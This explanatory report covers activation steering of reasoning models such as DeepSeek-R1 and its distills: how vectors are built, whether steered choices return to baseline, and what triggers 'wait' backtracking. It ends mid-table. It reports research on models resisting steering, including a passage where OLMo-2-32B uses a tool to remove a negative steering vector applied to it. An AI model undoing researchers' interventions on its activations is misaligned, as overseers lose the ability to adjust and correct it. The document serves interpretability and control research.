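# How reasoning models backtrack and correct themselves when their activations are steered

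## What do steering, reasoning traces and backtracking mean?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector (a list of numbers that represents a direction) to the model's internal activations while it runs. This can shift the output toward a topic, a judgement or a choice. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. When researchers steer such a model toward a choice it would not otherwise make, its reasoning sometimes favours that choice for a few sentences, then the model writes "wait" and ends with the choice it would have made without steering. In other cases, its reasoning leads to the steered choice and the model stays with it.

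### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

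P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the model's own words. A model that has written "the gamble looks better" cannot delete that sentence, so it can visibly change course only by writing more text.

Inside the model, every token position has its own long vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, defined it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The update at layer ℓ, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states it, is plain addition:

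h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, an outside vector can be added at any depth, and later layers will read it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. They also saw hints that some components do this by reading a signal and writing out its negative. In principle, such components could counteract an injected vector before any doubt appears in the text.

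### The steering formula

Steering adds one term to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the model unsteered. Steering does not change the model's weights.

The most common recipe for v is the difference of means. A researcher collects one set of examples that show a behaviour (D₊) and another set that do not (D₋), runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

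v = (mean of h over D₊) − (mean of h over D₋)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their examples from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer, and they recorded the activations at that letter. In Llama 2 13B Chat, which is not a reasoning model, a vector for corrigibility (acceptance of being corrected or changed) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1 and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. The sycophancy vector lowered the probability slightly at both strengths, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56. Because a vector's label only describes the examples used to make it, its effect still has to be tested.

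The method in this form dates from August 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method that year to make answers more truthful, and Zou and colleagues followed with a family of techniques they called "representation engineering". In December, Panickssery's group used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to average out noise. Earlier, in 2022, Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent to find steering vectors, which was slower and required a new search for each vector.

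Values of α from different papers are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used values of 1 and −1, and Turner and colleagues report that values typically stay below 15. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) scaled their vectors to length one and used values up to 900.

The effect of steering strength on a choice is easiest to state in log-odds. If an option has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount per unit of strength, so the probability follows an S-curve. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again not a reasoning model,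 with yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things that fit a given persona. Their fitted model, which also included the number of example answers in the prompt, gave predictions that correlated at 0.98 with probabilities not used to fit it. The pattern holds only over a limited range of strengths. They used strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, and the pattern broke down beyond such limits. In at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

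A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the same space as h, so it can serve as v. Bigelow and colleagues mention this as an alternative to the difference of means.

### Reasoning traces and how R1 came to write them

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so researchers mostly work with models whose weights are public. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with public weights that also showed its reasoning in full. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its output format in *DeepSeek-R1*. The reasoning trace is the text between an opening marker and a closing marker, and the final answer follows. The same network generates both token by token, and the answer is conditioned on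 the trace.

DeepSeek first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. Simple rules scored each attempt for a correct result and proper use of the markers, and training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

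Guo and colleagues found that the model almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it in sharp spikes after step 8,000. A wider list of ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common over the whole run. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, so longer traces may account for part of the late rise.

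DeepSeek trained R1 itself through a longer process. It collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, fine-tuned the base model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate reasoning samples, kept about 600,000 with correct answers, and added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions. It then fine-tuned the original base model again, this time on the combined samples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

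DeepSeek made the distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning six existing models on the same 800,000 samples. They appear in much of the steering literature because they are small enough to experiment on. Four come from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 8 billion (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 70 billion. These models learned to write "wait" by imitating text. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) caution in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 itself may have picked up this and other human-sounding habits partly by imitation, because DeepSeek filtered its training data heavily and had people correct some of it.

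Marjanović and colleagues also found that a typical R1 trace restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, and then goes back over that answer in one or more further cycles, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before reaching a final answer. In one of their examples, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets a total of three bolts almost at once, then rechecks its reading of the phrase "half that much" several times and gets three each time.

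Backtracking here means that the model stops partway through its trace, questions what it has written and tries again. The robe problem shows that this can happen without any change of answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition, counting only passages where the model abandons its approach for another. They also found a steering vector for this behaviour. By their count, the distilled models backtrack more than ordinary models of similar size. The distilled models also write about twice as much, with 27.6 sentences per response against 14.4.

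### Where the vector can act

With a reasoning model, a researcher has to decide which tokens to steer:

- the prompt, before the model has written anything;
- the reasoning trace, with the vector switched off at the marker that closes it;
- the final answer, after an unsteered trace;
- all tokens from beginning to end.

Work on ordinary chat models does not match this list exactly. Turner and colleagues added their vector at a few positions in the prompt, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) used only the final token position. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, which in a reasoning model would include both the trace and the answer.

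A steering vector continues to affect later tokens after it is switched off, because attention lets each new token draw on the residual streams of earlier ones. If steering stops at the end of the trace, the answer still depends on both the words the model wrote under steering and the altered activations at those positions.

### An invented example

Suppose a model must choose between a certain $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000 (all numbers here are made up). Without steering, its log-odds for the gamble are −1, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, so its unsteered choice is the certain $500. A researcher then adds a vector for risk-seeking to the model's activations. This raises the log-odds by 2, to +1, and the probability of the gamble to 73%.

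The same push would change the probability much less if the model's preference were stronger. If the log-odds started at −4, a probability of about 2%, the push would raise it to only about 12%, and the model would still take the $500 about 88% of the time.

If the model answers at once, there is no more to tell. A reasoning model writes a trace first, and under the same steering the trace might run:

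> The gamble pays $600 on average, and that beats $500. So the gamble looks better. Wait, four times out of ten I would leave with nothing, and I only get to play once. I'd rather have the $500.

The final answer is then the sure sum. This is a recovery, because the text moved toward the steered choice and then came back. If the trace had gone on from the $600 average to further reasons for gambling, it would have been a rationalisation. Resistance means only that the final answer stayed at the unsteered choice, so the outcome would still count as resistance if the trace had never moved toward the gamble.

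The same kind of arithmetic can describe how a model returns to its original choice while it is still being steered. Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence in a prompt and the push from a steering vector add up in log-odds. If the sentences after "wait" counted for −3, they would take the invented model from +1 to −2, and the probability of choosing the gamble would fall back to 12% with the vector still on. But the evidence in their experiments was a list of example answers that the researchers supplied, so the results don't show whether a model's own second thoughts add up in the same way.

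The example also shows two ways to misread an experiment. The first is to read the flip rate, the share of cases in which steering changes the final choice, without a baseline. A model that picks the gamble 27% of the time will make different choices in 39% of pairs of unsteered runs. The second is to conclude from a low flip rate that the model resists steering, when the vector may just be ineffective. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, choices of this sort, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and added their vectors at every token. A vector computed from the difference between words for risk and words for safety hardly moved the choices, but vectors fitted to the model's own earlier judgements of gambles moved them in both directions.

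The invented example leaves two questions open. The first is whether real reasoning models also return to their unsteered choices and, if so, what causes this. The second is whether the effect of steering depends on which part of the text is steered, and in particular whether it lasts longer when the reasoning is steered than when only the answer is.

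## Do steered reasoning models return to their unsteered choices?

In some tests, steered reasoning models give much the same final answers as unsteered ones. Most researchers score only the final answer and not the reasoning trace, so it is harder to tell whether the models switched to a different answer and then returned, or never switched. The evidence that R1-family models return to their unsteered preferences as they reason is anecdotal. In the closest test, which used a different reasoning model, steering changed the model's choices.

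### Four outcomes behind one flip rate

A flip rate hides the difference between four things that a steered model can do:

- never move: the trace and the final answer both favour the unsteered choice throughout;
- move and recover: the trace starts to favour the steered choice, turns back, and ends in the unsteered choice;
- waver and then flip: the trace raises doubts about the steered choice or changes sides, but the final answer is the steered choice;
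- flip with no sign of conflict: the trace heads for the steered choice and stays there.

Suppose a researcher steers two models on 100 questions each, and 20 final choices change in both, a flip rate of 20% (these numbers are invented). In model A, 80 traces never move toward the steered choice and 20 go straight to it. In model B, 10 traces never move toward the steered choice, 70 move toward it but return to the unsteered choice, 15 waver before settling on the steered choice, and 5 go straight to it. The vector affects only 20 of model A's traces, so a better vector might change more of its choices. In model B, the vector affects 90 traces, but most return to the unsteered choice.

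Sorting traces this way requires a rule for when a model has held an answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides one for an unsteered model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The model's leading answer can be read at every step. A run contains a reversal if one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, and a different answer later does the same and becomes the final answer. By this rule, 32% of the base version's runs contained a reversal.

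Runs with a reversal were more accurate than runs without one, but only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer. Reversals and the word "wait" also occur without steering, so a researcher who finds them in steered traces has to count them in unsteered traces too.

### Steering the full R1

In 2025, Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the inside of neural networks, steered the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes how the company trained two sparse autoencoders on R1's activations, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, then steered the model by strengthening single features.

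Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response. This failed with R1, where steering worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats this stock opening as part of the prompt. Attention sinks, which are tokens with far higher activations than the rest, provide some support for this. They usually appear at the start of a response, but Goodfire also found them near the end of R1's opening phrase. Researchers measuring resistance to steering could therefore be misled, since a vector that fails from the first token may work if they apply it a dozen tokens later.

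One of Goodfire's two examples is the question "What is 1024 times 2?", with a feature for division turned up. Multiplying gives 2,048 and dividing gives 512, so the answer shows which operation the model used. The other is "What is the meaning of life?", with a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" that should shorten the model's thinking. In both examples, Goodfire tried a range of strengths up to 10 and marked those at which steering succeeded.

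More surprisingly, when Goodfire set the steering strength too high for some features in R1, the model returned to its original behaviour. Its output became incoherent only when Goodfire raised the strength further. In an ordinary model, increasing the strength of a feature for dogs typically makes the output more and more about dogs until it stops making sense.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises its confusion when its activations are disturbed too much, and then stops and corrects its course. The company connects this with the way reasoning models backtrack on hard problems, but says it had not systematically investigated how often the effect occurs or what causes it.

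The hypothesis is plausible, but the observation compares runs at different strengths, whereas recovery happens within a single run. If R1 was correcting itself, some traces at the strengths where multiplication returned should start dividing and then switch back to multiplying. Goodfire gives no count of such traces. The vector may also just stop working as intended beyond some strength, so that the model never starts to divide. Bigelow and colleagues found that the regular relation between strength and choice broke down outside a limited range in an ordinary model too, so odd behaviour at high strengths isn't by itself evidence of self-correction. Self-correction under steering also isn't unique to reasoning models. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, saw successful verbal corrections in 3.8% of steered responses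 from Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model.

### A bias vector that moved Llama but not its R1 distill

The clearest numbers on resistance concern cognitive biases. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, wrote 470 test items in 11 categories, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one alone). Each item has a lure, the answer a biased reasoner would give, and the lure rate is the share of items on which the model gives that answer.

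The main comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which share an architecture. Without steering, Llama's lure rate was 33.2% and the distilled model's was 25.5%. The distilled model was still highly vulnerable to the base-rate and conjunction items, which left plenty of room for steering to raise or lower its lure rate.

The steering vector was the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a distinction from activations, here taken before the model has written anything. This direction was added continuously at a fixed strength and tested on the three most vulnerable categories. In Llama, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, a range of 37.5 percentage points before rounding, and none of the outputs were incoherent. In the distilled model, steering at each of four layers, including the one where the probe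 worked best, moved the lure rate by no more than 5.0 points over the full range of strengths, with no trend.

This shows resistance to steering, but it is not evidence of recovery. The lure rate counts only final answers, so it would stay flat if the vector never affected the reasoning, or if it did and the model returned to its unsteered choice every time. It would also stay flat if steering switched 15 answers to the lure and 15 others away from it.

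Of these readings, I'd expect "never moved" to be the default until someone scores the traces.

The distilled model's activations still carried the distinction between the two kinds of item, since a probe could tell them apart, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the answers. One possible reason is that a direction measured before the trace begins fits later parts of the trace poorly. Liu and Sreedhar found that the probe's ability to separate the items changed during the reasoning, though they don't treat this as evidence about causes.

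They claim only that a single direction of fixed length, added in the same way throughout, can control Llama and fail to control the distilled model. Their results do not rule out success with strengths calibrated to the model, vectors that change during the run, steering at many layers, sparse autoencoder features or nonlinear methods. They also tried steering around the final answer and saw no effect, but this was a weak test because the steering barely changed the model's predicted probabilities on the prompt.

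Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer some support from a different model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, they had little success flipping the answers of OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Other work on steering biases has not yet covered reasoning models. *CogBias* (2026) reports partial success in reducing four families of bias and lists DeepSeek-R1 as a future direction.

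A model that resists a bias vector is not necessarily unbiased. Liu and Sreedhar point out that a model can avoid the lure and still give another wrong answer. In their unsteered comparison of two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, the lure rate was 19.6% for the ordinary version and 0.4% for the reasoning version. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no reliable difference in bias between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts in four other comparisons, using 30 short scenarios and 12,350 calls. The estimate leaned slightly toward more bias in the reasoning models.

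### Two small experiments on forums

To see whether a model's choice shifted and then returned, a researcher has to check its answer before the reasoning trace ends. The forum post *How do LLM answer change along a reasoning trajectory?* did this by forking a trace every five tokens, with three continuations at each fork. The model was asked whether to lie to a close friend about a terrible novel the friend had spent years writing. Some runs were steered toward honesty, some toward dishonesty, and others were left unsteered.

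The author reports that the answers varied a bit between random continuations and that steering changed them a bit. The experiment used a single question and gave no counts, so it can support little more than that. When a reader asked how to interpret the graph, the author agreed that it was unclear and offered to delete it until there was a better one. Consistent with Goodfire's observation, the author also found thinking models surprisingly hard to steer, and had to include reasoning examples and thinking tokens when collecting the activations for the vector. A vector made from ordinary text may miss the state that a model is in while it reasons.

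In another forum experiment, the author fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on school mathematics problems to write irrelevant reasoning and then give a correct answer. Each steering vector was the fine-tuned model's average activations minus the original model's. Subtracting the vector measured at the start of the trace made the fine-tuned model's reasoning coherent again, and at a strength of about 1.0 the trained habit was gone. Adding the vectors to the original model changed little or nothing, so it was much easier to steer the model back to its usual way of reasoning than away from it.

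The fine-tuned model also went back to its default reasoning on its own when inputs differed from its training problems, and did so more often the more they differed. It was undoing a change made by fine-tuning, not by steering. The model had probably learned the odd habit only for problems like those in its training data, as the author suspected. The post gives no rates for these reversions, and some of the steered outputs were ungrammatical or repetitive.

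### Direct tests on preferences

No published experiment appears to have steered an R1 variant toward a preference and counted how often its reasoning trace returned to its unsteered choice. Three studies from 2026 come close.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied how the small model Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode on, chose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. Unsteered, the model followed expected value closely, taking the gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum and declining it otherwise. They then added vectors for emotions such as fear and anger. Fear made the model more cautious, but it still gambled more readily when the gamble paid better.

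They measured the change by fitting a utility function, which describes how much a sum of money is worth to the chooser:

u(x) = x^ρ

At ρ = 1, every dollar counts the same. Below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, so a sure sum becomes more attractive. The unsteered model had a ρ of about 1, and fear steering lowered it gradually as the steering strength rose. Suppose a model with this utility function must choose between $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000. It prefers the gamble if 0.6 × 1,000^ρ is greater than 500^ρ, which is true when ρ is above about 0.74. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.8 would not change the choice, but lowering it to 0.7 would. A shift in preference can therefore produce no flips if the options differ enough in value.

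In Tak and colleagues' experiments, the effect of steering a model towards an emotion at least partly persisted through its reasoning. They argue that reasoning can even make a model more vulnerable, because it lets the model rationalise the emotion. On many of their tasks, steering without the thinking mode changed little more than style. However, the vectors had smaller and less reliable effects than prompts that told the model to feel an emotion, and they had no clear effect on some tasks, such as judgements involving stereotypes.

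The results conflict with the simple idea that reasoning gives the model time to correct itself. They don't refute it for R1, because Liu and Sreedhar used a different model, different vectors and a different task. The model may also have had less to correct here, since a lure is a wrong answer that careful work can expose, whereas a cautious choice between two gambles need not be a mistake. Tak and colleagues did not count how many traces hesitated or turned back, so their choice data don't show which flips were smooth and which followed some conflict.

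A vector for fear changes preferences only indirectly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a vector for preference itself. The model had to choose between two tasks, and the researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task in the prompt and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. This controlled the choice, and the effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering only one task worked less well, and the result depended on the direction. With two benign tasks, subtracting enough of the vector from one fully controlled the choice, while adding it gave only a small boost. In a test that only added the vector, this weak effect might have been mistaken for resistance.

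Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether the effect of steering lasts after the steering stops. They built their steering vector from the difference between passages about good and bad psychological states. Seven models each visited two meaningless "zones", with names like Zone K7, and wrote a few sentences about each zone on six separate turns. The researchers steered each model only during the turns for one of the zones. They then stopped steering and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

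The models tended to choose the zone with the positive vector and avoid the one with the negative vector. Part of the effect came from the words, because steering made the passages more cheerful or more gloomy. To isolate the rest, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the passages without steering, and applied the vector only while the model reprocessed this fixed text. They measured preference as

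m = ln P(steered zone) − ln P(other zone)

and compared m with and without the vector in the model's stored activations. The text was identical, yet m still shifted in proportion to the dose. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and random vectors had much smaller effects.

This tests preference directly, but the model had to reply with only the name of a zone, so it had no reasoning trace in which to reconsider. In a separate experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for controlling its own steering. It regularly removed a negative vector, more often at higher doses and significantly more often than it removed random vectors. The model undid the steering by using a tool, though, not by reasoning its way back to an earlier choice.

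### A measure of how much of the push survives

The following measure is this report's own. It compares the effect of steering at the end of the trace with the effect at a fixed midpoint:

survival = (final shift from baseline) / (shift at the midpoint)

Suppose a model picks the gamble 20% of the time without steering. Under steering, it would pick the gamble 70% of the time if it had to answer halfway through its trace, but it picks it only 30% of the time at the end. The final shift is 10 points and the midpoint shift is 50, so survival is 10 / 50 = 0.2. A fifth of the push is left. Other invented results with the same baseline would look like this:

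| Midpoint | End | Survival | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 1.3 | the later reasoning added to the push |
| 70% | 70% | 1.0 | the push lasted in full |
| 70% | 30% | 0.2 | most of the push was lost |
| 70% | 20% | 0 | the model returned to its baseline |
| 22% | 21% | 0.5 | the midpoint shift is too small to interpret |

The last row may describe Liu and Sreedhar's distilled model. If a vector hardly moves the trace, dividing by the midpoint shift mostly magnifies noise, and the accurate conclusion is that the model never moved.

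A researcher can get the midpoint figure by cutting the trace halfway, inserting the marker that closes it and recording the answer, much as the forked-trace experiment did at shorter intervals. Unsteered traces need the same measurement, because a model's preference can change as it reasons even without steering. If the unsteered model picks the gamble 40% of the time at the midpoint and 20% at the end, then steering added only 30 points at the midpoint and 10 at the end, so survival is 10 / 30, or about 0.33.

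A single midpoint can also miss a recovery that happened earlier in the trace, so it helps to cut at several points. Because survival is an average, a value of 0.2 could mean that four out of five traces that moved came all the way back, or that every trace came most of the way back. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the individual traces.

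## What makes a reasoning model write "wait", and does it change the answer?

When a reasoning model proposes an answer and then writes "wait", it usually proposes the same answer again. Researchers can steer a model to write "wait" more or less often, and one steering direction that does this tracks the model's stated confidence. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, science questions and puzzles, which have right and wrong answers. It is still relevant to steered preferences because it gives a rough idea of how often "wait" appears without steering.

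### How rarely backtracking changes the answer

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected about 9,400 complete traces from three 32-billion-parameter models answering questions from three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones. They then used a language model to mark every answer proposal, which they defined as a sentence that gives an answer and after which the reasoning model could plausibly stop.

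| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Backtracking word after a mid-trace proposal | Backtracking word after the final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The last two columns show how often words such as "wait", "but", "hmm" and "alternatively" come straight after a proposal. More than half of the mid-trace proposals were followed by such a word, yet in 84% to 89% of traces the model never proposed a second answer. The figures after the final proposal are low partly by definition, because a proposal counts as final only if the model makes no more after it.

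Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found the same pattern in eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1 and two of its distilled models. When they compared each candidate answer in a mathematics trace with the one before it, the answer was the same over 90% of the time. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of these comparisons. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

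Kang and colleagues also cut some traces short at a candidate answer, closed the reasoning and let the model finish. It gave a different answer in less than 0.5% of cases. This gives some support to cutting a trace halfway to find out which choice the model favours at that point, but the test only used traces that ended correctly and had proposed the correct answer more than six times.

A stricter definition of backtracking gives a similar result. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for real changes of strategy in over a million traces from small models being trained by reinforcement learning. About 6.3% of traces contained one, and these traces were generally less accurate than the rest. Hard problems may cause both more changes and more errors, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean the changes did harm. Reconsidering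 can help. When the researchers asked a model again and added a cue to reconsider, accuracy rose in cases where the model had been uncertain, by 8.4 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

### Making a model backtrack on purpose

Venhoff and colleagues made their backtracking vector from the traces of three distilled models, two based on Qwen and one on Llama. The models worked on 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in which a model gave up one approach for another. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean activation over these passages. They used up to ten tokens per passage and included the token just before it, so that the vector would also reflect the moment the model switches approach.

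This produced one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, they estimated how much adding each candidate just before a backtracking passage would change the model's next-token probabilities:

effect ≈ v · (gradient of L with respect to h)

Here L measures the change in those probabilities and h is the residual stream at that layer. The method, attribution patching, takes little compute because it uses a gradient calculation instead of a separate run for each candidate. The researchers excluded the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. They chose layer 12 in the Llama model, layer 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

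On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The test measured how much they backtracked, so it doesn't show whether their answers changed.

A vector made partly from passages that begin with "wait" might encode little more than that word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, therefore took activations from earlier in the text. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made it:

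1. GPT-4o labelled the backtracking passages in 300 reasoning traces.
2. The researchers tried different windows of tokens before each passage. The best one ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtrack, which usually covers the start of the preceding sentence.
3. They ran both models on the same traces and recorded the activations at layer 10.
4. For each model, they subtracted the average over the whole dataset from the average over these windows.
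5. They added each of the two vectors to each of the two models during generation, and counted the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

Both vectors were about equally effective at making the distilled model backtrack. Neither had this effect on the base model, even though one came from that model's own activations.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

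which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. Some similarity is unsurprising, since the distilled model started out as the base model and the researchers ran both on the same text. The difference in effect is more informative. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that the distilled model learned to respond to it by backtracking.

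It is unclear what that something is. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to convert the base model's vector directly into token scores, and the scores did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but". In a forum summary, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they also investigated whether the vector represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. In unsteered traces, the direction was often active where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suspect the direction is one of several triggers for backtracking.

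In a control experiment, adding random noise to the activations also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, in text that still seemed coherent. The effect was much smaller than that of the backtracking vector, but almost any disturbance may cause a few extra "waits" in a steering experiment.

### The features behind "wait"

To find out which parts of a distilled model produce hesitation words, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to make it. At each layer, they kept the original model's feed-forward part and trained a second network, the transcoder adapter, to supply what fine-tuning had changed:

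distilled feed-forward output ≈ original feed-forward output + adapter output

The adapter, like a sparse autoencoder, has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to part of the change that fine-tuning made.

In one trace, the model correctly worked out that the two numbers it needed, 21 and 49, add up to 70. Its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction and found that features that directly promote hesitation words contributed most. Those features depended on the original model's representations and on a second group of features, which respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. The proposed answer, 70, made no meaningful contribution, and the researchers found no adapter feature that checked the answer or represented doubt.

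The changes from fine-tuning therefore seem to trigger "wait" automatically. Hu and colleagues caution that the original model's feed-forward layers might still do some checking, since their method analyzes only what fine-tuning added.

They identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the adapter's total. Removing them from the adapter cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and shortened responses by more than half. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. The researchers also used a cruder method to suppress the hesitation features in the distilled model itself, which again shortened responses but reduced accuracy slightly more.

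Other work has shortened traces by steering against reflection, which includes checking as well as backtracking. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reports that models used 16.9% fewer reasoning tokens on average across six combinations of model and benchmark, with accuracy largely preserved. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied its steering vector only at the start of each paragraph of the trace. QwQ-32B then used 32% fewer tokens on school mathematics problems and lost 0.14 points of accuracy. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reduced its tokens by a similar share on the harder MATH-500 but lost 3.8 points. Some reflection is evidently useful, especially for small models on hard problems.

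### Confidence as a trigger

If most "waits" don't correct an error, something else must often trigger them, and uncertainty is an obvious candidate. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps, but the distributions overlapped so much that entropy alone would be a poor predictor of reflection. Cheng and colleagues, who compared mid-trace and final answer proposals, found no significant relationship with entropy.

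They had more success with the confidence that a model states. After each proposal, they inserted an unfinished sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9, and computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits:

confidence = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

They then split the proposals at the median rating and sampled 100 from each half. They averaged the activations at the end of the inserted sentence for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. Backtracking words often follow mid-trace proposals and almost never follow final ones, so this direction should control backtracking well.

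Cheng and colleagues tested both directions by steering a single token. The table shows the difference between steering up and steering down in the probability that a backtracking word comes next (in percentage points) and in stated confidence (on the 0-to-9 scale).

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
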